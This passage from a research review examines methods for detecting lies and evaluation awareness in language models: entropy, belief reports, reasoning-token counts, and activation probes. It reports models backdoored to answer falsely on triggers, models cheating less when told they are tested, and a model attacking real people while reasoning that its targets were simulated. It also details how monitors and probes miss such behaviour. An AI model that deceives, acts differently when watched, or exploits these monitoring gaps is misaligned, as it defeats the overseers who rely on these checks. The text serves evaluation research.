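When the models gave false answers, entropy rose in GPT-OSS and GLM and fell in Qwen, although Qwen's drop for the honest-seeming falsehoods was within the margin of error. A rule that treats high entropy as a sign of lying would therefore rank Qwen's false answers as more honest than its true ones. Entropy also differs more between models than between any one model's lies and its honest answers. A cutoff low enough to catch GPT-OSS's average lie would also flag Qwen's average honest answer.

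### False answers that models report as true

Belief reports also failed in one test by Asad and colleagues, which used models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. A version of Qwen2.5 72B got 6% of the questions right with the trigger and 97% without it. Yet its average reported belief was 0.87 for its false answers, barely lower than the 0.89 for its correct ones. Belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53, so none could separate its false answers from its correct ones.

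False answers from the other five backdoored versions were easier to detect. Low belief identified them with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85, and token probability did better in most of the versions, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.98. Token probability therefore has some use, but it did best on false answers that models had learned in training, which may not be lies.

Whether such a model is lying depends on what it treats as true once the trigger appears. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or produce the words as a reflex. They require a model to know the truth in the conversation where it says something false, and the Qwen model's belief reports suggest that it doesn't. Some researchers would still call it a liar because it gives the right answer in other contexts. Cooney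 and colleagues also surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that most of these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. When a detector does badly on such models, the reason may be that their statements were wrongly labelled as lies.

### How far the labels inflate the scores

The AUROCs for belief depend on GPT-5 Nano's labels, and there are two reasons to think those labels flatter the belief reports.

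GPT-5 Nano had the correct answer to each question and instructions not to flag a response that matched it unless the response was misleading in some other way. The flagged responses should therefore be mostly wrong, while the unflagged ones include the right answers. A belief report that only tracked whether an answer was right would get a good AUROC without distinguishing lies from honest mistakes. A fairer test would compare the model's lies with its honest mistakes.

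The labels and the belief reports also share a source, the model's reasoning. The model wrote this reasoning just before reporting its beliefs, and GPT-5 Nano read it when assigning the labels, though it didn't see the reports. If the model acknowledges in its reasoning that its answer is false, GPT-5 Nano is likely to flag the response and the model is likely to report low belief. If the model lies without mentioning the truth in its reasoning, both measures could miss the lie.

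A rough calculation suggests that this matters. In a check against human labels, GPT-5 Nano missed 11% of the responses that people called deceptive and flagged 11% of the others. Suppose it made errors at the same rates on Qwen's 261 MASK responses, of which it flagged 66, and that the errors had nothing to do with reported belief. Then only about 63% of the flagged responses would really be deceptive, and 97% of the unflagged ones really would not be. Under the formula that Santilli and colleagues derived for random labeling errors, even a perfect detector would appear to score only

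$$0.5 + (0.63 + 0.97 - 1)(1 - 0.5) = 0.80$$

Reported belief scored 0.864. Either the monitor was more accurate on MASK than in the human check, or some of its errors correlated with the belief reports and raised their score. On DeceptionBench the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.89, so the measured 0.884 is possible only if reported belief is an almost perfect detector. The human check can't show which explanation is right, because the human reviewers read the same reasoning as the monitor.

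GPT-5 Nano's labels often differed from those of other judges. On 600 responses, Cohen's kappa was 0.63 with Claude Sonnet 5, 0.60 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The kappa between Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna was higher, at 0.80.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study. They trained 13 models to hide something and confirmed the hidden belief by finding it in the models' written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 82%. The other detectors, one based on token probabilities and two on activations, scored 81 to 85% when models were prompted to lie, but only 50 to 65% on the trained models. The judge's lead is partly an artifact, because only models with legible reasoning qualified for the test. The token-probability detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to unrelated follow-up questions,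 so it didn't measure the lie itself either.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Some companies hide a model's reasoning but disclose its length. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, asked whether the length alone reveals a lie. They predicted from cognitive load theory that a lying model would reason for longer, because it has to work out the truth and then suppress it. Three models answered 210 multiple-choice questions while playing a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care what is true. The researchers expected the bullshitter to reason least, because it doesn't need to work out the truth.

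The table shows the typical number of reasoning tokens in the other two roles, as a multiple of the truth-teller's, and how often the bullshitter happened to answer correctly.

| Model | Liar | Bullshitter | Bullshitter's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.11 | 1.10 | 12% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.04 | 2.07 | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.13 | 4.05 | 41% |

All three models did reason longer when lying. Gemma also skipped its reasoning in 28% of its truthful responses but in only 6% of its lies. But the prediction about the bullshitter failed, which undermines the explanation. GPT-OSS used twice as many tokens when playing a bullshitter, even though it gave the right answer three times out of four. The token count seems to depend at least as much on whether the instruction is odd as on whether the model is lying.

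Qwen's reasoning suggests that the extra tokens may have causes other than deception. Part of it was about what the role required, and sometimes about whether the role was a test of Qwen's safety training. Lying also meant choosing among three wrong options instead of giving the one right answer. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They could add a role that is just as unusual but honest, such as a truth-teller who must always choose the correct answer's letter by an elaborate rule. If that role also doubled the token count, the extra tokens would have little to do with deception.

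The responses that Asad and colleagues collected differ in the same direction under different instructions. On the ethical dilemmas, asking for a false answer made the whole response 5 to 16% longer in Qwen3, 31 to 51% longer in GLM and 37 to 68% longer in the smaller GPT-OSS, while asking for a persuasive true answer changed the length by about 10% at most. These models were again told to give false answers, and a model that lies without being told to might not reason for as long.

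Morales and colleagues cite an earlier, conflicting result from a 2024 hackathon report by Bakkireddy and Bakkireddy, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo produced fewer tokens when deceptive than when truthful. That model doesn't reason before it answers, so the report counted the tokens of the answer itself. Both results could be right, since a model may use more tokens to plan a lie but fewer to state it. An evaluator who sees only the total token count for each response would have to know which effect is larger in that model before interpreting the count.

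## Evaluation awareness: recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

When told to play a liar, Qwen 3.5 sometimes reasoned about whether the role was a test of its safety training. Such remarks worry evaluators because a model that behaves better in tests than in real use will look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness means distinguishing a test from real use, but researchers apply the term to at least four things, and a text statistic that measures one of them may be unrelated to the others.

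### Four meanings of evaluation awareness

A student pastes a multiple-choice biology question from her homework into a chatbot. An evaluator posing as a jealous boyfriend types, "hey how do i get into my gf's phone". The homework question is real use that looks like a test, and the message about the phone is a test that looks like real use. An evaluator could ask four questions about either one:

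1. Does the prompt look like a test?
2. Can the model tell whether it is a test?
3. Does the model say that it is a test?
4. Does the model act differently because of this?

Resemblance to a test is a property of the prompt, and format features such as lettered answer options measure it directly. Perplexity might measure it too, because benchmark questions follow templates and many have leaked into training data. But a model also predicts the Lord's Prayer well, so low perplexity doesn't show that the model takes a prompt for a test.

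Recognizing a test is a capability, and a prompt's format can't show whether a model has it, because the format is the same for every model. If a model answers more cautiously when it detects a test, the entropy of its answers might change, but it is hard to say in which direction. None of the experiments described below tested perplexity or entropy as a sign of evaluation awareness, so using either for this purpose would be guesswork.

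Keyword counts are most likely to work when a model says it is being tested. They would correctly count "this might be an evaluation", but they would also count "let me test the function" and miss "this scenario seems contrived".

A statistic computed from one answer can't show that a model acts differently when it recognizes a test, because showing this requires comparing two conditions. An evaluator could compare keyword counts between the conditions, but when Nayan and colleagues tried a keyword rule for refusals, it missed nearly all the shifts that an LLM judge found.

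### Test format and test context

Linear probes can separate benchmark questions from chat messages almost perfectly, but the two differ in layout as well as purpose, so a probe may detect only the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this with four sets of prompts. The first contained questions from standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and math. The second contained opening messages from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. The third contained ShareGPT messages that a language model had rewritten as test questions, mostly multiple choice. The fourth contained opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark about reasoning in dialogues.

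The table shows how often two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified items in each set as evaluation. The standard probe learned only from the benchmark questions and the original chat messages. The paired probe learned from all four sets, so layout no longer predicted the label.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
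| Dialogue lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as test questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was 99% accurate on the two kinds of prompt it had learned from but averaged 51% over the four sets, about the same as guessing. The drop was due to layout rather than formal language. When the chat messages had an academic tone but no test layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

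Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, but it may have learned to recognize the source datasets instead. Both deployment sets come from ShareGPT, and Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sets. A ShareGPT message about fixing a spreadsheet is still about a spreadsheet when rewritten as a multiple-choice question, so the probe could have relied on what ShareGPT users tend to ask about.

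The perfect score on the dialogue lines is also suspicious, since the opening line of a dialogue gives a reader almost no clue that it comes from a benchmark. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the original chat messages. The paired probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. A probe that detected evaluations in general should have classified at least some of them correctly.

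A fairer check would train the probe on some datasets, test it on different ones, and compare its performance with that of a word-count baseline. The objection doesn't affect the result for the standard probe, which clearly responded to layout.

### Results from 37 open models

Nayan and colleagues asked models directly instead of using a probe. In their main experiment, 37 open models judged whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from a test or from real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a base model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

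The best AUROC on Devbunova's prompts was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, because both models relied on format. They classified nearly all of the benchmark questions as tests, but also nearly all of the rewritten chat messages.

Even the 0.622 scored by Gemma 3 1B may overstate its ability to recognize tests, since models that small were near chance on the transcripts. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, which is further below 0.5 than Gemma's score is above it. A score that low means that the model systematically ranked the prompts the wrong way round, so something other than their purpose was driving its answers, and the same thing could have raised Gemma's score. The low scores are good evidence that models rely on format. They are weaker evidence that models can't recognize tests, because nobody could recognize a lone line of dialogue as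 part of a benchmark.

Nayan and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 9B whether texts came from testing or deployment, and it was right 57.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 42.7% when the prompt opened with a statement that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing, and to 33.8% when a warning about retraining was added. A probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of 0.99 in both cases. Nayan and colleagues conclude that rewriting the prompt destroys the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact.

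This conclusion is too strong. The rewriting put the same words in front of every text and left the texts unchanged, so a word-count baseline might have kept working too. The paper lists surface-feature baselines among its methods but gives no results for them. The failure of the model's answers also has a simple explanation. Gemma answered "testing" 42 points more often when told that it was being tested, which is a reasonable response to that information. The result comes from one model, and a simpler probe, based on the difference between the average activations of the two classes, stayed near chance.

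### Agreement between six measures

Nayan and colleagues then scored each model on six measures of evaluation awareness and correlated the scores. Only 1 of the 15 correlations was significant. The correlations test convergent validity, because at least three of the measures are supposed to show whether a model can tell a test from real use: its AUROC on the transcripts, its AUROC on Devbunova's prompts, and the AUROC of a probe on its activations. The transcript AUROC correlated at −0.18 with the AUROC on Devbunova's prompts and at −0.11 with the probe's AUROC.

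With about 32 models, the 95% interval around −0.18 runs from roughly −0.50 to +0.18. This rules out strong agreement but not a weak positive relation. The true uncertainty is larger because the models aren't independent. For example, Qwen3 14B with and without reasoning counts as two models.

Nayan and colleagues infer that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things. They may be right, but invalid measures would also correlate weakly, and some of these measures are doubtful. The labels of Devbunova's prompts have the problems described above. The probe score is the best result from any layer of the model. In Gemma 3 12B, the best layer scored 0.81 and the average layer 0.51. Picking the best of 47 layers inflates the score by an amount that differs between models. The table also covers only one trait, so unlike a full multitrait-multimethod matrix, it can't show how much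 of any agreement comes from shared methods.

The significant correlation (−0.79) was between a model's score on the transcripts and how much its compliance with harmful requests changed when the prompt called the situation real, graded or hypothetical. The models that were better at recognizing tests tended to change less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if recognizing a test made models behave differently. Model size doesn't explain this, since the correlation is still −0.77 after controlling for it. General competence might, because a well-trained model could be good at both reading transcripts and refusing consistently. Controlling for size doesn't rule this out, because parameter count is a poor measure of how well a model was trained.

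### Recognition when someone asks

Larger commercial models recognize tests more reliably. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. They asked several questions about each transcript, such as whether the interaction served a practical need or measured the model's performance, and scored it by the share of questions the model answered with "evaluation". AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

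Some of this could come from the mix of transcripts. Agentic sessions, in which a model works with tools, made up 44% of the real use but only 24% of the evaluations. A rule based only on this difference, labeling every chat an evaluation and every agentic session real use, would have an AUROC of 0.60.

The wording of the questions also matters. Questions that work well for one model can perform near chance on another, and using one fixed set for all models lowered some AUROCs by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore use a separate sample to choose up to five questions for each model.

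Li and colleagues also found that a transcript's style affects how realistic models judge it to be. Six models each judged real coding sessions produced by all six. Because every session was real use, the scores should not have depended on which model wrote it, but the writing model's identity explained 11.25% of the variance. All six judges rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. A company could therefore make its tests look more or less realistic to a model by changing which model wrote the transcripts they are compared with. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a model's tests with real sessions from its own family.

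The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated what lets a model recognize a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding sessions in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. They first ran the simulation on ordinary tasks taken from AISI staff's use of Claude Code, a coding assistant. When shown one simulated and one real session, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

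Models were much better at recognizing a test when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. The task itself made them suspect a test, so a more realistic simulation would not help. Souly and colleagues point out that this need not invalidate the test. A model given such a task in real use would also be suspicious, so its behavior in the test could still be representative.

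Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognize a test when asked as an upper bound on its unprompted recognition, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Saying so without being asked

In the sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues also counted how often models brought up testing unprompted. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include any mention of a possible test, even when the model then treated the situation as real. GPT-5 scored 0%, but the institute had no access to its reasoning, so neither this count nor a keyword count could detect mentions of testing there.

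The Opus 4.5 version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at identifying them when asked. The gap between identifying tests and mentioning them widened with Opus 4.6. Detection when asked rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, according to the institute's figures quoted in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator who tracked only mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

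Mentions and internal signals also fail to line up from one prompt to the next. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe's score on each prompt with an LLM judge's rating of how openly the model's output acknowledged a test. In six models, the correlation never reached 0.19 at any layer. This sounds like almost no relation, but mentions were rare, and that limits how high the correlation can go. If a share $p$ of outputs mention a test, even a perfect probe reaches only about

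$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The limit is 0.41 for Olmo 3 32B, where 6.1% of outputs received a rating above zero, and 0.07 for Nemotron 49B, where 0.17% did. The highest correlation that Heidari and colleagues found, 0.188 in Qwen3 32B, corresponds to a respectable AUROC of about 0.74. But random directions reached 0.134 in the same model, or an AUROC of about 0.67, because both figures come from the best layer. Random directions did better than the probe in four of the six models. These results are therefore evidence against a link, but weaker evidence than the low correlations alone would suggest.

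A high rate of mentions would not show that a model can tell tests from real use, because a model that mentioned tests in every conversation would also have a high rate. An evaluator would need to compare that rate with the rate in real sessions with similar tasks. Counts of mentions may also become less useful as models change. Monitors typically read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-deployment testing that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let monitors catch them.

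Models' remarks about tests also differ in kind. Donnelly and colleagues had a judge distinguish remarks that a prompt is a test question from remarks that someone is testing the model's conduct. In Qwen3.5 27B, 34.5% of answers to MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, contained remarks about test questions, and none contained remarks about being tested on conduct. On HarmBench, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%. A count of the word "test" would combine the two kinds, although only a model that thinks its conduct is being tested has an obvious reason to behave better.

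### Awareness that a model keeps to itself

If a new model mentions tests less often, it may recognize fewer of them or just mention fewer of those it recognizes. To study recognition without mentions, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model trained to have a known property. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of AI models that add the sign "§" to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed talk of tests from the model's reasoning. Researchers can then use the sign to label whether the model believed it was being evaluated when it gave each answer, without asking it.

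Telling the model whether it was being evaluated changed how often the sign appeared. When the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated, the share of HarmBench answers with the sign rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. When the prompt said that it was not, the share fell below 1% on every dataset tested. Without either statement, though, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a lower share than in real conversations from the WildChat collection (14.8%).

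So the sign mostly indicates exam-style questions. The training may have encouraged this, because Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark examples only if the sign appeared and WildChat examples only if it didn't. A model could fit those examples by recognizing which dataset each came from, and Devbunova's paired probe may have relied on the same shortcut.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three methods could predict the sign from activations before the model wrote it. The first was a linear probe. The second, the Jacobian Lens, translates an activation into the words it makes more likely. The third, an Activation Oracle, is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, using activations from just before the model began reasoning.

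| Dataset | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

On BBH, every prompt starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, better than anything in the table. Someone who saw only the probe's AUROC of 0.850 might have taken it as evidence that the probe had found hidden awareness.

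Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably detect unspoken awareness. The scores are low even though they come from the best of 10 probes, 22 lens readings and 18 oracle readings, and picking the best tends to inflate scores. But the sign the methods were scored against may also be the wrong criterion. If it marks exam-style questions, a probe that correctly detected suspicion of a safety test would score badly.

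### Whether awareness changes behavior

Donnelly and colleagues summarize two studies that seem to disagree. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. Knecht and colleagues added such mentions to the reasoning of open models, or deleted them, and found that the answers changed little if at all. Both results could be right, because an obviously harmful request may make a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal.

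An experiment on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, supports this explanation. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity changes most when the model writes that it is being tested, and held them at their usual values. Mentions of tests nearly disappeared, and refusals became less common. But refusals also fell in answers that didn't mention a test, and the mentions accounted for only 4 to 10% of the drop. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons also directly make the model more likely to refuse. A count of such mentions could therefore predict refusals fairly well, even though deleting the mentions would hardly change how often the model refuses.

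Calling a request hypothetical is a poor way to test whether evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior. Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model real and hypothetical versions of 2,587 tasks. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% on the real versions to 10.7% on the hypothetical ones, but compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), as ambiguous answers made up most of the difference. A model could also reasonably treat a hypothetical request more leniently without recognizing a test.

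Nayan and colleagues used steering to push Llama 3.1 8B toward its internal "evaluation" direction without changing the requests. This raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 2.5 points. A model might behave worse in tests if it treats the consequences as unreal, although evaluators usually worry that it will behave better.

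Telling a recent model directly that it was being tested had a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that offered a chance to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers a single task. It shows that Fable 5.2 changes its behavior when told about a test, but not whether it would have noticed the test unaided.

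Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models act on evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found that internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. This measure is closer to what evaluators need than a count of mentions, which includes cases where the model only considered that it might be in a test. But cheema objects that the report gives almost no detail on how the choices changed, and the 43% could include both cases where the model hid misconduct and cases where it double-checked its arithmetic.

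A model may also talk about being tested without acting on a belief that it is. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A keyword count would have picked up the talk of simulation and might have led an evaluator to excuse the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

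## Whether behavioral tests and internal measurements do better

If a model's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to what it will do, an evaluator might prefer to ignore the text and measure the model's activations. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. The model represents the trait in its activations.
2. The probe reads that representation and not something that merely accompanies it.
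3. The reading does not depend on the wording of the text.

If all three hold, a probe could detect sycophancy in curt text and cheating in calm text, which a count of warm or agitated words would miss.

### Whether the model represents the trait

Probes have a better chance of detecting events, such as a lie the model is telling now, than tendencies, because a model may not represent its own dispositions. A chatbot might drop correct answers under pressure just because of how its weights respond to an insistent user, and its activations may contain no sign of this when no one is insisting. Cooney and colleagues also think that someone could probably train a model to have a bad goal without making it aware enough of the goal to report it honestly.

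The best evidence on lies comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and the same denial, yet a probe on the activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. With a cutoff chosen on data like the probe's training data, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

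The probe might have detected familiarity instead of lying, since only the lying model had learned about that goal in training. In many of their tests, the researchers guard against this kind of error by scoring both "Yes" and "No" as replies to the same question and taking the difference. The goal is equally familiar in both cases, so familiarity should mostly cancel out.

### Probes compared with word counts

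In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) compared probes with a word-count baseline on four kinds of text. They trained the probes on Qwen2.5 7B, then moved them to other models by matching the models' activations on unlabeled text. The table gives AUROCs. "Jailbreaking" means detecting prompts written to get a model past its safety training, and "moderation" means detecting content that a platform might remove.

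| | Word counts | Probe, original model | Probe moved to Qwen2.5 3B | Probe moved to Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

The original model's column is the fairest comparison, because the moved probes had no labeled examples from their new models. There the probe led by 14 points on sentiment, where a word count can misread phrases like "not bad", and by 7 points on toxicity. It gave no improvement on jailbreaking. When Lee and Kondor removed every test example that contained one of the 50 most predictive words, no jailbreaks remained.

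Removing those words lowered the word-count baseline's AUROC on toxicity to 0.751, while the probe transferred to Qwen2.5 3B stayed above 0.95. This test favors the probe because it removes the words the baseline relied on but not those the probe may have relied on. A fairer test gave the toxic and harmless examples similar vocabularies. The baseline then scored 0.706 and the probe 0.852, about 10 points below the probe's usual result. On jailbreaks with matched vocabulary, the baseline still scored higher, at 0.828 against 0.778.

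McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a clearer advantage for probes. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. On six outside datasets, the main probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 and far outperformed a word-count classifier. But they had used another word-count classifier to remove training examples in which words like "trivial" gave away the answer. This removed much of what a word count could learn, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary data.

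Probes also depend on wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" so that alarming words appeared in both the safe and the unsafe class. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second set of prompts, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) controls for topic more strictly by comparing each planted attack with the same conversation without the attack. Layout can also cause probe errors, as Devbunova's rewritten chat messages showed.

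### What the probes add

A probe with a lower AUROC than a word count could still have incremental validity, since combining them could improve on the word count alone if the two made different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found something similar with small language models as monitors. They passed a probe's uncertain cases to a fine-tuned 1B model and averaged the two scores. This worked better than either monitor alone, even though the 1B model was weaker than the probe. When the 1B model was prompted rather than fine-tuned, the combination did much worse than the probe alone.

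On sentiment, the probe outperforms word counts by enough that it must capture information they miss. But sentiment, toxicity and high stakes are properties of a text, so any person or model that understands the text well can detect them. In the high-stakes study, the largest prompted language models had higher average AUROCs than the probes, without access to the activations. These comparisons therefore show that probes detect properties of a text better than word counts do, but not that a probe can detect a disposition that careful readers would miss. The results on model behavior are less consistent. Duszenko's probe for sycophantic reasoning did much better than word counts in Llama but worse in Falcon.

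Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, asked what internal readings reveal beyond text classifiers and the model's behavior. They tested 38 ways of detecting harmful requests from the activations of 15 models. Readings taken at the end of the user's request were largely independent of whether that model would refuse, but ordinary probes at that point did only about as well as classifiers that used a standard numerical summary of the text. In every model, word counts ranked reworded requests better than Latent Guard, an existing internal monitor.

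Just before the model's reply, the activations revealed more. Mishra and colleagues set the cutoff so that the monitor flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. It caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the refusals themselves. To find out where the gain came from, they looked at requests that one model refused and another answered:

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

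Here $\pi_{AB}$ is the AUROC with which model A's readings pick out the requests that A refused, and $\pi_{BA}$ is the same for model B. If both sets of readings measured only how harmful a request is, they would rank these requests identically. An AUROC of 0.7 for A's refusals would then mean 0.3 for B's, and $\Pi$ would be 0. A positive $\Pi$ means that each model's readings follow its own decisions.

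The gain followed the refusal decision, and part of it came from refusals that the keyword rule had missed. Such a monitor can catch a request that the model nearly refused, but it would fail against a jailbreak that leaves the model with no tendency to refuse.

### Lie detectors on trained models

The three detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested without the model's reasoning all did much worse on trained models than on prompted ones, although a probe that reads a representation of lying should work however the lie came about. The table gives the median for each detector. The answer probe reads activations while the model answers, and the follow-up probe reads them when the model replies to "did you lie?". The log-probability detector is based on "yes" and "no" replies to unrelated questions.

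| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained models, the answer probe classified barely better than chance, but it still tended to score lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75). Much of the problem was the cutoff, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

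Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender. The answer probe and the log-probability detector did poorly on these models too, so the kind of lie was enough to make them fail without that training. The follow-up probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop in accuracy.

*Telling FIBS* trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, and they worked well in the same hidden-goal setting. The best of them combined activations from six layers and many tokens. Both the data and the probe design changed, so it is hard to say which improved the results.

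### Lies that nobody asked for

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models a system prompt containing an awkward fact, such as a security breach, and a user's question about it. Most of the lies they collected followed an added instruction to deceive, which nobody gives a chatbot in ordinary use. But the 8B model told 271 of its 2,979 lies without that instruction, and the 70B model told 122 of its 2,928.

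A linear probe scored instructed lies above truthful answers to the same prompt in 90% to 100% of comparisons. For spontaneous lies, a probe trained on the model's own answers did so in 61% of comparisons for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model. A probe trained on pre-written answers did so in 54% and 53%, respectively. At the working cutoff, the probe flagged 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

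The overall AUROC for the 70B model was 0.98, which obscures the problem because spontaneous lies made up only 4% of the total. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and at chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that the lies the detector missed are subtle. In one case, a religious leader asks a logistics assistant how safe the community's donations have been. The answers labeled "truthful" and "deceptive" both praise the system and then disclose, in nearly the same words, that explosives got through. The detector scored the two answers within 0.01 of each other, and the error may well be in the label rather than the detector.

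*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a much smaller drop. A probe trained on instructed lies by Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, and a probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Luikham first filtered the spontaneous answers with an LLM judge, which may have left mostly clear lies. The comparison also didn't match each lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt, so differences between scenarios could have helped the probe. The result is evidence that the two kinds of lie share something inside the model, but the matched comparison better indicates how a detector would perform on subtle lies.

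### How a probe can learn the instruction

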